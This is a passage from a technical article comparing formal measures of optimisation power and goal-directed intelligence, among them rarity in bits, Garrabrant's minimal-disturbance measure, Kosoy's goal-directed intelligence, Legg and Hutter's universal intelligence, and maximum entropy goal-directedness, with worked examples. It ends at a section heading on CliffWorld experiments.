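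Both units depend on outcomes that the agent may never bring about. If we list an impossible outcome worth 70 among the possibilities, the strong agent's share falls from 1 to 0.05. We can prevent this by using the best outcome the agent could actually achieve, but we then have to work out what that is. The standard deviation isn't affected by impossible outcomes but is very sensitive to rare disasters. If the default includes a one in a thousand chance of an outcome worth −1,000, the strong agent's score drops from 1.53 to 0.14.

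### Utility above the worst outcome

mattmacdermott tried to keep the bits and bring utility into them. His starting point was that achieving the second best outcome of three should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. In place of the default probability of doing at least as well, he used the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, measuring utility from the worst outcome $w$:

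$$-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\text{ at least as good as }x}p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}$$

Shifting or rescaling utility does not change this fraction. In the example with eight outcomes, the strong agent scores 2 bits, the erratic agent 1.17 and the limited agent 0.64.

But the measure is too sensitive to the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. mattmacdermott says that a made-up outcome with zero probability and a very low utility can push the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the default utility would then come from avoiding this outcome, which is guaranteed anyway.

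He is right that the made-up outcome ruins the measure, but the formula gives a different result from his. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the scores rise to 2.99, 2.00 and 1.41 bits, almost exactly the rarity scores. Measured from −1,000, the eight real outcomes all have nearly the same value, so the scores depend almost entirely on the default probabilities and lose the information about utility that the measure was supposed to add.

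The measure also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the second best always scores zero bits, whether it is close to the best or the worst, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum and the fraction is therefore 1. In the example that opened this section, the reliable agent scores zero and the gambler 0.40, which is still the wrong order.

### Utility as description length

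*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) connects utility with bits differently, by treating an optimiser as something that makes the world easier to describe in a particular code. Suppose the code gives short descriptions to building sites with a finished house and long ones to sites with piles of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house then shortens the site's description.

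The best code for a distribution $q$ spends $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits on outcome $x$, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. We can turn any utility function over finitely many outcomes into such a distribution by making better outcomes more likely:

$$q(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

The description of $x$ then takes $\log_2\sum_y 2^{u(y)}-u(x)$ bits. The first term is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length. In the example, the sum is 255 and its logarithm is 7.99, so X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X5 takes 2.99 and X0 takes 7.99. The average description length is 0.99 bits for the strong agent, 2.49 for the erratic one, 2.99 for the limited one and 4.49 for the random one.

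johnswentworth splits the average length into two parts. One is the entropy of what the agent brings about, which measures how unpredictable it is. The other is the KL divergence of that distribution from the target $q$. (A reader noticed that the post appears to print the two distributions in the wrong order.) If the entropy can't change, optimising means making the world resemble the target as closely as possible.

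When entropy varies, resemblance to the target alone is a poor guide to expected utility. The erratic and random agents both diverge from the target by 1.49 bits, so the erratic agent's 2-bit advantage comes entirely from its lower entropy, 1 bit compared with the random agent's 3.

johnswentworth hoped that this equivalence would help to put the theory of agents on an information-theoretic footing. It doesn't provide a natural unit for optimisation, as mattmacdermott points out, because the bits are just units of utility under another name. If we double every utility, the strong agent's lead over the limited one grows from 2 bits to 4. johnswentworth's own derivation produces a whole family of targets for the same preferences, one for each positive rescaling of the utility function, and nothing in the preferences picks out one of them.

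### Six conditions and what they leave

After these failures, the August 2023 follow-up started instead from the properties a good measure should have and looked for measures that satisfy them. It defines the score as a function $S(p,p_a,u)$, where $p$ is the default distribution, $p_a$ is the distribution that results from the action, and $u$ is the utility function.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
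|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | $S$ is continuous in $p$, $p_a$ and $u$ |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | $S(p,p_a,\alpha u)=S(p,p_a,u)$ for $\alpha>0$ |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a number to all utilities changes nothing | $S(p,p_a,u+\beta)=S(p,p_a,u)$ |
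| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero | $S(p,p_a,u)=0$ if $E_a[u]=E_p[u]$ |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | $S(p,p_a,u)>S(p,p_b,u)$ if $E_a[u]>E_b[u]$ |
| Convex-linearity | The score of a gamble between two results is the average of their scores | $S(p,\lambda p_a+(1-\lambda)p_b,u)=\lambda S(p,p_a,u)+(1-\lambda)S(p,p_b,u)$ for $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 |

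They added a seventh, informal condition that the measure should be interesting and not weird. A measure is weird if an impossible outcome can ruin it. An interesting measure has to lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

The rarity measure satisfies the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. The opening example shows that it isn't strictly monotonic. It isn't continuous either. If we raise the utility of X6 towards that of X7, the strong agent keeps its 3 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 2. Altair's ratio, unlike the rarity measure, changes under translation.

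The six conditions turn out to leave almost no choice. The proof starts from convex-linearity. Whatever an agent brings about is a gamble over certain outcomes, so its score has to be the average of the scores of those outcomes. If $v(x)$ is the score for bringing about $x$ with certainty, then

$$S(p,p_a,u)=\sum_x p_a(x)\,v(x)$$

By strict monotonicity, averages of $v$ must rank all gambles in the same order as averages of $u$. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows only one kind of difference between two functions that rank all gambles alike, namely a shift and a positive rescaling. So $v$ is the original utility function on another scale. The zero condition fixes the shift, because the default itself has to score zero. This leaves

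$$S(p,p_a,u)=\frac{E_a[u]-E_p[u]}{c(p,u)}$$

where $c$ is a positive number that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the agent does. The invariance conditions require $c$ to grow in proportion when we rescale utility and to stay the same when we shift it. Continuity requires it to vary smoothly. In the other direction, any formula of this kind satisfies all six conditions.

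We have to exclude constant utility functions, because the conditions contradict each other if they are allowed. Suppose we shrink all utilities towards zero. By the scaling condition the score stays the same, but by continuity it has to approach the score of an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, which is zero, so every score would have to be zero.

The standard deviation and the largest possible gain are both valid choices of $c$, as long as the default gives every outcome some probability. The difference between the best and worst utilities is also valid. Another option, given as an example in the follow-up, is to divide by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, but this works only for agents that prefer the first outcome to the second. For an agent with the opposite preference, every improvement would get a negative score.

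The authors take the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure satisfying all six conditions is interesting, since any such measure is expected utility on a new scale. They leave open whether a subtle choice of $c$ might be useful, for instance to make scores comparable between a hard problem and an easy one.

The number $c$ is the same for all agents that share a utility function and a default, so it cancels when we compare their scores. Under every measure that satisfies the conditions, the scores of the strong, erratic and limited agents are in the ratio 7 to 4 to 3. The theorem does not cover measures that also use other facts, such as how much computation each agent needed, because the conditions involve only the default, the result and the utilities.

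It also doesn't show that the conditions are right. A reader questioned strict monotonicity with the example of someone who wants to maximise income. This person can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to score higher, although the robbery seems harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. If robbery is neither enjoyable nor lucrative, being able to do it isn't very impressive, however difficult it is. The disagreement is over whether optimisation power should measure how difficult a result is or how desirable it is.

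### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested a measure that combines difficulty with desirability and gives up convex-linearity. It begins with disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world, whatever anybody's goal. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score is

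$$\min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]\,\ge\,E_a[u]} D(p\,\|\,p')$$

The limited agent always brings about X5, which is an infinite disturbance by this standard because it rules out seven outcomes that the default allows. But a much smaller change would also achieve an expected utility of 5. It would raise the probability of X7 from 12.5% to about 35%, lower that of X0 to about 5%, and change the others by smaller amounts. That disturbance would be only 0.33 bits, so the limited agent scores 0.33, and the rest of its disturbance adds no expected utility.

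The erratic agent scores 0.62 bits by the same method. The strong agent's score is infinite, because only a certainty of X7 has an expected utility of 7. This is awkward, because an agent that reliably finds the best of eight outcomes gets the same score as one that reliably finds the best of a billion.

The infinity comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. With $D(p'\,\|\,p)$ instead, the strong agent scores 3 bits, the erratic agent 0.60 and the limited agent 0.32. A noisy maximiser then reaches a given expected utility with the smallest divergence, and its strength is about 0.46 to match the erratic agent and 0.32 to match the limited one. But this version isn't continuous. Like the rarity measure, it drops the strong agent's score from 3 bits to 2 when X6 becomes exactly as good as X7.

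Garrabrant's original version satisfies the other five conditions once we add a rule for agents that make things worse. The follow-up subtracts the smallest disturbance that would bring such an agent's result back up to the default expected utility. An agent that always brings about X0 then scores −1 bit, because an even chance of X0 or X7 would restore the average of 3.5. This rule is meant for accidental damage. For agents that lower utility deliberately, the follow-up suggests using the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as much harm. An agent that always brings about X0 then scores minus infinity, the opposite of the strong agent's score.

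The erratic agent also shows what we lose without convex-linearity. Getting X7 for certain scores infinity, so the average of the scores for X7 and X4 would also be infinite, but the erratic agent scores only 0.62 bits. Garrabrant's measure therefore applies to an agent's whole distribution over outcomes, and we can't obtain it by averaging the scores of single results. If we watched the erratic agent play a hundred times, we would first have to estimate its expected utility and then compute the score from that.

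The follow-up calls this a tolerable loss for anyone who doesn't insist on the analogy with information theory, in which every event carries its own number of bits. It says the most promising next step is to ask how scores should combine over a series of tasks. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and a measure of optimisation might have to meet a similar requirement. Garrabrant's measure, with the KL divergence reversed, does so in at least one case. If an agent faces two independent copies of the same problem and its utilities add, matching its total expected utility takes exactly twice as many bits as matching it on one copy.

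### Comparing the four agents

The measures that satisfy strict monotonicity give these scores in the example with eight outcomes:

| Agent | Gain in expected utility | Share of possible gain | Gain in standard deviations | Garrabrant's measure in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.5 | 1 | 1.53 | infinite |
| Erratic | 2 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Limited | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

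The agents are in the same order in every column because they share a goal and each measure rises strictly with expected utility. Any of these measures, or expected utility itself, is therefore enough to tell which of two agents with the same goal optimises more.

The measures disagree about the size of the gaps between agents. The erratic agent optimises a third more than the limited one when measured by share of possible gain or by standard deviations. Garrabrant's measure puts it at nearly twice as much, because each further unit of expected utility requires a larger disturbance than the last. The strong agent's lead over the erratic one is modest in the first three columns and infinite in the fourth. We can't tell from the agents' behaviour which gap is correct, because that depends on whether we care about how much good the agent did or how far it had to push the world away from its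 default.

Rarity ranks the four agents in the same order here, but the rankings can differ. If X5 is worth 5.9 instead of 5, all the measures in the table rank the limited agent second, but rarity still ranks the erratic agent above it, with 2 bits for the erratic agent and 1.42 for the limited one.

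## Measuring an agent against other possible agents

Expected utility doesn't show how hard a result was to achieve, and rarity among outcomes can exaggerate the difficulty. Armstrong's agent that prints 0 scores more bits on a printer with more digits, although its program is one of the simplest possible. One remedy is to count policies instead of outcomes, so that an agent counts as a strong optimiser if few other policies of comparable simplicity would do as well. The printing agent then scores close to zero on any printer.

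Since there are infinitely many programs, we have to weight them, and the standard weighting favours short ones. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. If we wrote programs by flipping coins, we would get any particular $n$-bit program with probability $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced a prior of this kind in 1964. It formalises Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

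The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it, much as it depends on the programming language in practice. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, began with the simplest definition of a goal-directed policy, as one that is optimal for some utility function and prior. Every policy meets this definition, because we can construct a utility function to fit it, or a prior under which any other behaviour ends in disaster.

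Her measure of goal-directed intelligence therefore charges for the goal and the beliefs. Take a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ over how the environment responds to actions. A rival is any policy $\pi'$ whose expected utility under $\zeta$ is at least as high as that of $\pi$. The policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some choice of $U$ and $\zeta$, every rival satisfies

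$$C(\pi')\ \ge\ C(U)+D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+g$$

Here $C$ is a cost in bits, $\zeta_0$ is a simplicity prior over environments, and $D$ is a version of the KL divergence.

A utility function that rewards only the agent's actual behaviour contains a full description of the policy, so it is about as complex as the policy. The policy is also among those it is compared with, so $g$ is close to zero after this complexity is deducted. Kosoy intends the divergence to prevent the prior from being tailored to the policy in the same way. A policy scores highly only if some goal is much simpler than every program that achieves it at least as well as the policy does. This is possible because checking a solution can take far less computation than finding one.

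The cost $C$ covers computation as well as length. Kosoy imagines a program that first prepares a decision procedure, as in training, and then runs it. She adds up the program's length, the memory each stage uses and the logarithm of the time each stage takes, with a weight for each resource. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search through all $n$-bit answers, which takes about $2^n$ steps, adds roughly as much to $C$ as storing an $n$-bit answer.

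### A lookup table and a search program

Suppose a puzzle has a single correct answer, 40 bits long, and utility is 1 for printing it and 0 otherwise. A program that checks answers takes 15 bits (real programs are much longer), so the utility function has a complexity of 15 bits. One agent stores the answer in a lookup table and needs 45 bits, 40 for the answer and 5 for the instruction to print it. Another agent searches for the answer and needs only 20 bits, 15 for the checker and 5 for a loop that tries every answer. But it may run for about a trillion steps, which adds 40 bits if we count the full base-2 logarithm of the number of steps.

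| Program | Cost if time is free | Cost if time has its full price |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 45 | 45 |
| Search program | 20 | 60 |
| Cheapest rival minus the cost of the goal | 5 | 30 |

Both agents reach the same expected utility, so they have the same rivals and the same score for this goal. If time is left out of a rival's total, the score is 5 bits, because the search program has the lowest total. If time is counted at full weight, the table has the lowest total and the score is 30 bits. As the weight on time increases from zero, the score rises steadily until the weight reaches five eighths of its full value, then stays at 30 bits. If only preparation time is left out, the search can run in advance and store its answer, so the lowest total is again little more than 20 bits.

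A program that prints an arbitrary 40-bit string also takes 45 bits, but a utility function that rewards it has to contain the string and so takes about 40. The program's score is therefore about 5. The measure clearly separates this program from the two that solve the puzzle if running time counts in full, but not if running time is ignored.

A reader raised essentially this problem with a later version of the measure, which Kosoy (2023) calls the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM) in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. ADAM uses Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how much computation is needed, and compares agents using the goal and prior that give each one its highest score. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, maximises expected reward under a simplicity prior and has an infinite score.

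But the reader pointed out, in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that a short program can approximate such an agent extremely well if it runs for long enough, and a few bits are enough to specify an astronomically long running time. A superb optimiser can therefore be a short program, and it would get a low score because no policy scores more than its own complexity. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She expects the version without a penalty for computation to be only a toy model, and wants a realistic version to penalise computation.

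### Drawing a rival at random

Instead of finding the cheapest rival, we can draw a policy $\pi'$ at random from a simplicity prior $\xi$ over policies and find the probability that it does as well:

$$-\log_2 P_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big(E_{\pi'}[U]\ge E_{\pi}[U]\big)$$

This is the rarity measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. Kosoy has said that if we fix the utility function and the agent's prior, Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is essentially the computationally unbounded variant of her own.

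The two versions can differ when there are many rivals. If 1,024 policies would do as well and each takes 30 bits to describe, the version that uses the simplest rival gives a score of 30 bits. The chance of drawing one of these policies is 1,024 times $2^{-30}$, or $2^{-20}$, so the other version gives 20 bits. Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the simplest rival, because she doesn't know whether the alternatives have all of its properties. How closely the versions agree is an open problem.

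When agents have different goals, Kosoy recommends subtracting the complexity of the utility function from the score. Her example is an algorithm that works equally well for every utility function but has the current one written into its source code. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,000 bits, one goal takes 100 and another takes 500. If no shorter programs do as well, the uncorrected scores are 1,100 and 1,500, although the algorithm is equally capable with either goal. Subtracting each goal's complexity gives 1,000 in both cases. One participant in that discussion wasn't sure that the uncorrected difference was a fault, because an algorithm with a goal written into it can't yet pursue any other.

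For two agents with the same goal and prior, the deductions cancel. Any rival that matches the stronger agent also matches the weaker one, so the stronger agent never scores lower, but the two may score the same. In the puzzle, an agent that prints the right answer nine times in ten scores the same 30 bits as one that always does, if running time is penalised in full. A program could save one bit by storing only 39 bits of the answer and guessing the last, but it would be right only half the time, too rarely to match either agent. The two agents are equally hard to match, so counting rivals doesn't distinguish them, although expected utility does.

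### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also weight programs by simplicity, but their programs describe environments, not rivals. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they distilled from those of psychologists. In their model the agent and an environment $\mu$ take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with a total reward of at most 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in $\mu$, its universal intelligence is

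$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum includes all computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

The environment determines what earns a reward, so the task changes from one term of the sum to the next. One environment might reward winning at chess and another losing, and the agent has to discover which it is in. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation, repeats that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. The learner can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess. Universal intelligence measures versatility, so this ranking is plainly wrong as a measure of how strongly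 the two pursue victory at chess.

In a narrower sense, every agent in this model has the same goal, which is to maximise reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score is the expected reward of someone who doesn't know which environment they are in and holds the simplicity prior. Universal intelligence is therefore a form of expected utility, with reward as the utility function and the simplicity prior as the beliefs.

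Legg and Hutter use a story about twenty 10-dollar notes to explain why agents should be judged on their average score across environments. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note, until the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player could know. A score based on this game alone would favour the dim player, but most simple environments reward players who notice patterns.

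Their definition doesn't take computation into account. They argue that adding a limit on resources is superfluous if every real agent has such limits anyway, and wrong otherwise. If a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. An impossibly large lookup table that performed well in all these environments would also count as highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that such a table can score as close as we like to AIXI, which has the highest possible score. The table only needs to store AIXI's actions for long enough that later rewards hardly count. Bounded optimality, by contrast, judges a program against the best program that its machine could run.

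### Why some environments have to count more

Legg and Hutter can't give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many. Equal weights would be useless even if there were finitely many environments. Suppose an agent presses left or right twice, and each press earns 0 or 1. We weight every possible rule for assigning the rewards equally. Whatever happens on the first press, half of the remaining rules reward pressing left next, and half reward pressing right, so a careful learner and a coin-flipper both average a total reward of 1.

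This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a version for agents. His environments have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier state, and all environments of the same size have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

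The proof pairs up environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent visits that state at most once, so it behaves identically in both environments until it receives that reward. Each environment that gives a high reward for an action is paired with one that gives a low reward for it, so the differences in reward cancel out.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because their weights are unequal. They are right, but any advantage one agent has over another then depends on the weights. Fixing the utility function doesn't remove the problem. If every possible connection between actions and utilities is equally likely, even the strong agent has nothing to learn from.

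Hibbard questions whether simple environments should count most. He argues that Occam's razor favours short programs as explanations, but here the programs are tests, and longer programs make harder tests. If there are infinitely many environments, their weights must eventually shrink towards zero. He therefore proposes a finite set, written in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on program length. *Universal Intelligence* also acknowledges that complexity isn't the same as difficulty, since a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy.

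*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports connecting intelligence with the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that anyone who still averages over environments, but no longer favours the simpler ones, needs another reason to favour some over others.

Simplicity also depends on the point of view. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. For an agent that describes the world through its own observations, the rule "physics changes whenever all my pixels are black" is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would find the rule very contrived, because nothing in the laws of nature refers to that camera.

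### Bad reference machines

Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant between reference machines, but that constant can be large enough to change an environment's weight enormously. Hibbard shows that, for any environment, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. The machine runs the chosen environment when it reads the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of one half, and it needs very long programs to run any other. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum.

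Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hutter's later work with Leike is much less reassuring. They show that a "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, such as doing nothing. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any deviation.

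Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary simplicity prior. If the agent deviates, it expects a reward of at most 1/101, on a scale from 0 to 1, because only the ordinary prior allows any reward after a deviation. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent disobeys. An agent that always does nothing can learn to predict the results of doing nothing without ever learning what its other actions would achieve.

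Leike and Hutter use this prior to prove several results about universal intelligence:

- An AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score as close as we like to the minimum on the original measure.
- For any AIXI there is another reference prior on which it scores nearly 0, although other agents score nearly 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the highest possible score on some reference prior.
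- If the agent's lifetime is finite, there is a prior on which all policies score the same.

Two agents can therefore want the same reward and reason perfectly, yet have no agreed ranking. Suppose each has to press left or right once, after which it receives either the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. Agent A gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that left brings the reward and right brings nothing, so it presses left. Agent B gives the same weight to the opposite hypothesis, so it presses right.

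| Agent | Score using A's prior | Score using B's prior |
|---|---|---|
| A, which presses left | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 |
| B, which presses right | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 |

Avoiding priors doesn't help. We might say that one agent beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is beaten in this sense, because wherever two policies choose differently in a way that affects reward, some computable environment rewards the first policy's choice forever and punishes the second's.

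One reply is to allow only natural reference machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. They consider requiring that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short translation programs. However, somebody has to choose the standard machine, and the requirement may not exclude much. In the example with odds of 100 to 1, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to describe the policy, but "do nothing" is a very short description. Markus Müller had earlier tried to derive the natural machines mathematically and found no solution.

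Another reply is that agents should explore more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores enough to approach the best possible average reward whatever its reference machine. But it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it could meet this standard by entering a trap where its actions no longer affect its reward. Differences in priors matter less where mistakes are reversible. In one class of environments without traps, an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually performs optimally if it looks far enough ahead.

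*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) adds that nobody can compute the score exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a test. A test can estimate the score by running an agent in a sample of environments, but someone still has to choose the machine that generates them.

Kosoy regards her measure's independence from the reference machine as an advantage. Changing the machine shifts goal-directed intelligence by at most a constant, and an agent with an infinite score on one machine has an infinite score on all of them. This works well for large differences between agents, but the constant could easily exceed the 25 bits that separate the puzzle-solvers from the program that prints an arbitrary string.

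Her original formula also seems to penalise dogmatic priors too little. A prior that retains a share of 1/101 for $\zeta_0$ has a divergence $D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$ of at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits, however complicated the policy it enforces. A long and pointless policy could then look highly intelligent, because under that prior only equally long programs would match it. ADAM avoids this by considering only the simplicity priors of reference machines and penalising the machine's complexity. A dogmatic machine has to contain the policy, so it is about as complex as the policy, and the penalty brings the score back towards zero.

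Neither version settles the dispute between A and B, because both let us interpret each agent using whichever prior makes it look best. Each agent then gets credit for pressing the button it believes is right. To compare what A and B achieve, we still need a single prior for both.

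## Measuring how closely behaviour fits a noisy maximiser

A chess beginner loses most games, but assuming that the beginner wants to win still predicts their moves better than guessing at random among the legal ones. Several researchers therefore measure how well a goal predicts an agent's choices. No real agent always takes the best option, so they need a model of how an imperfect agent with that goal would behave. The usual model is the noisy maximiser.

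A commenter on Armstrong's second post of June 2012 suggested describing an optimiser by its strength parameter. An observer who knows the utilities can find the strength that makes the observed choices most likely. In the example with eight outcomes, this is the strength at which a noisy maximiser has the same expected utility as the agent. The strength is infinite for the strong agent, 0.46 for the erratic one, 0.32 for the limited one and zero for the random one. At a strength of 0.46, each outcome is about 1.6 times as likely as the next-worse one.

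These figures assume a long record of choices. After a single choice by the erratic agent, the best-fitting strength would be infinite if it chose X7 and about 0.1 if it chose X4.

The commenter noticed that the model breaks down when the default gives small probabilities to enormous utilities. Suppose outcomes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on have default probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At any positive strength, the exponential weights grow so much faster than the probabilities shrink that the weighted probabilities have no finite sum and can't be scaled to add up to 1. The commenter proposed replacing an option's utility in the exponent with its percentile under the default. This always works, but like the rarity measure, it discards information about how much better one option is than another.

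Strength has two other drawbacks as a score. It halves if we double every utility, and it is infinite for any perfect maximiser, whether it chooses from eight options or a billion.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid both drawbacks by scoring the quality of the prediction instead of the strength. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that a goal provides. There are four steps:

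1. Find every expected utility that some policy could achieve. If an agent simply picks one of the eight outcomes, this is every number from 0 to 7.
2. For each of these levels, find the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. It turns out to be a noisy maximiser with a uniform default, and each level has its own strength.
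3. From all these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actual choices.
4. Subtract the average that a uniform guess would get.

For a single choice among $n$ options, the score of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a)\big]-\log\frac{1}{n}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the noisy maximiser of strength $\beta$. If the agent makes several choices, we add up the improvements.

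For the mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best noisy maximiser gets an average log-probability of −0.50 nats and a uniform guess gets −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

The four agents score as follows:

| Agent | Fitted strength | Probability the best noisy maximiser gives to its choices | MEG in bits |
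|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | infinite | X7: 100% | 3 |
| Erratic | 0.46 | X7: 38%, X4: 10% | 0.60 |
| Limited | 0.32 | X5: 16% | 0.32 |
| Random | 0 | 12.5% for each outcome | 0 |

When the erratic agent picks X7, the noisy maximiser's prediction beats a uniform guess by 1.60 bits. When it picks X4, the prediction is 0.40 bits worse, so the average improvement is 0.60 bits. The limited agent always picks X5, but its score is low because a noisy maximiser can't favour X5 over X6 and X7. Even the best-fitting one gives X7 the highest probability, 29%, and gives X5 only slightly more than the 12.5% of a uniform guess.

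### The connection with KL divergence

With natural logarithms, the average in the formula for MEG equals $\beta$ times the agent's expected utility, minus $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the noisy maximiser's probabilities sum to one. The agent's behaviour affects this average only through its expected utility. An agent that always picks X5 gets the same MEG as one that picks X3 and X7 equally often, because both have an expected utility of 5.

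The fit is best when the noisy maximiser has the same expected utility as the agent. MEG then equals the KL divergence of that noisy maximiser from the uniform distribution. No other distribution with the same expected utility has a smaller divergence, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]=E_\pi[u]} D(p'\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is uniform. For agents that do better than chance, this is Garrabrant's measure with the KL divergence reversed, so perfect agents get finite scores. Always picking the best of eight outcomes therefore scores 3 bits, and always picking the best of a billion scores about 30.

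MEG's uniform guess is over actions, which matters when several actions lead to the same outcome. Suppose eight buttons bring about X0 to X7, and we add eight more that all bring about X7. Nine of the sixteen buttons now lead to the best outcome, and the strong agent's score falls from 3 bits to 0.83. This is reasonable if MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent succeeded by accident, but it means two agents can be compared only if they have the same buttons.

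### Scale, influence and agents that seek the worst

MacDermott and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling the utility function leaves MEG unchanged, because the best-fitting strength adjusts to the new scale. They also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one, and choosing at random scores zero. MEG is also zero for any utility function the agent can't affect.

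The rescaling can be negative, so an agent that always brings about X0 scores 3 bits, as much as the strong agent and far more than the erratic one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest putting a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than random choice.

We need that minus sign to compare agents that share a goal. With it, MEG always rises with expected utility, so both measures rank such agents in the same order. This also holds for sequences of choices in which the agent can see the full state of its environment, because the terms for intermediate states cancel when we add up the improvements. For a known goal, MEG is therefore expected utility on a new scale, which measures evidence against random choice.

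In these longer tasks, the noisy maximiser takes its own future mistakes into account. MacDermott and colleagues work backwards from the last decision to find the noisy maximiser's policy at a given strength. They then raise the strength if the agent achieves more utility than the noisy maximiser and lower it if the agent achieves less. This procedure finds the best fit because the fit has only one peak as strength varies.

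When an observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The class can't be too broad, because every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for some utility function defined on its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore usually define utilities over states of the environment instead. They also prove that if all of an agent's influence on a distant outcome passes through certain nearer states, the agent must look at least as goal-directed about those states as about the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without following the agent's effects indefinitely.

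### The CliffWorld experiments

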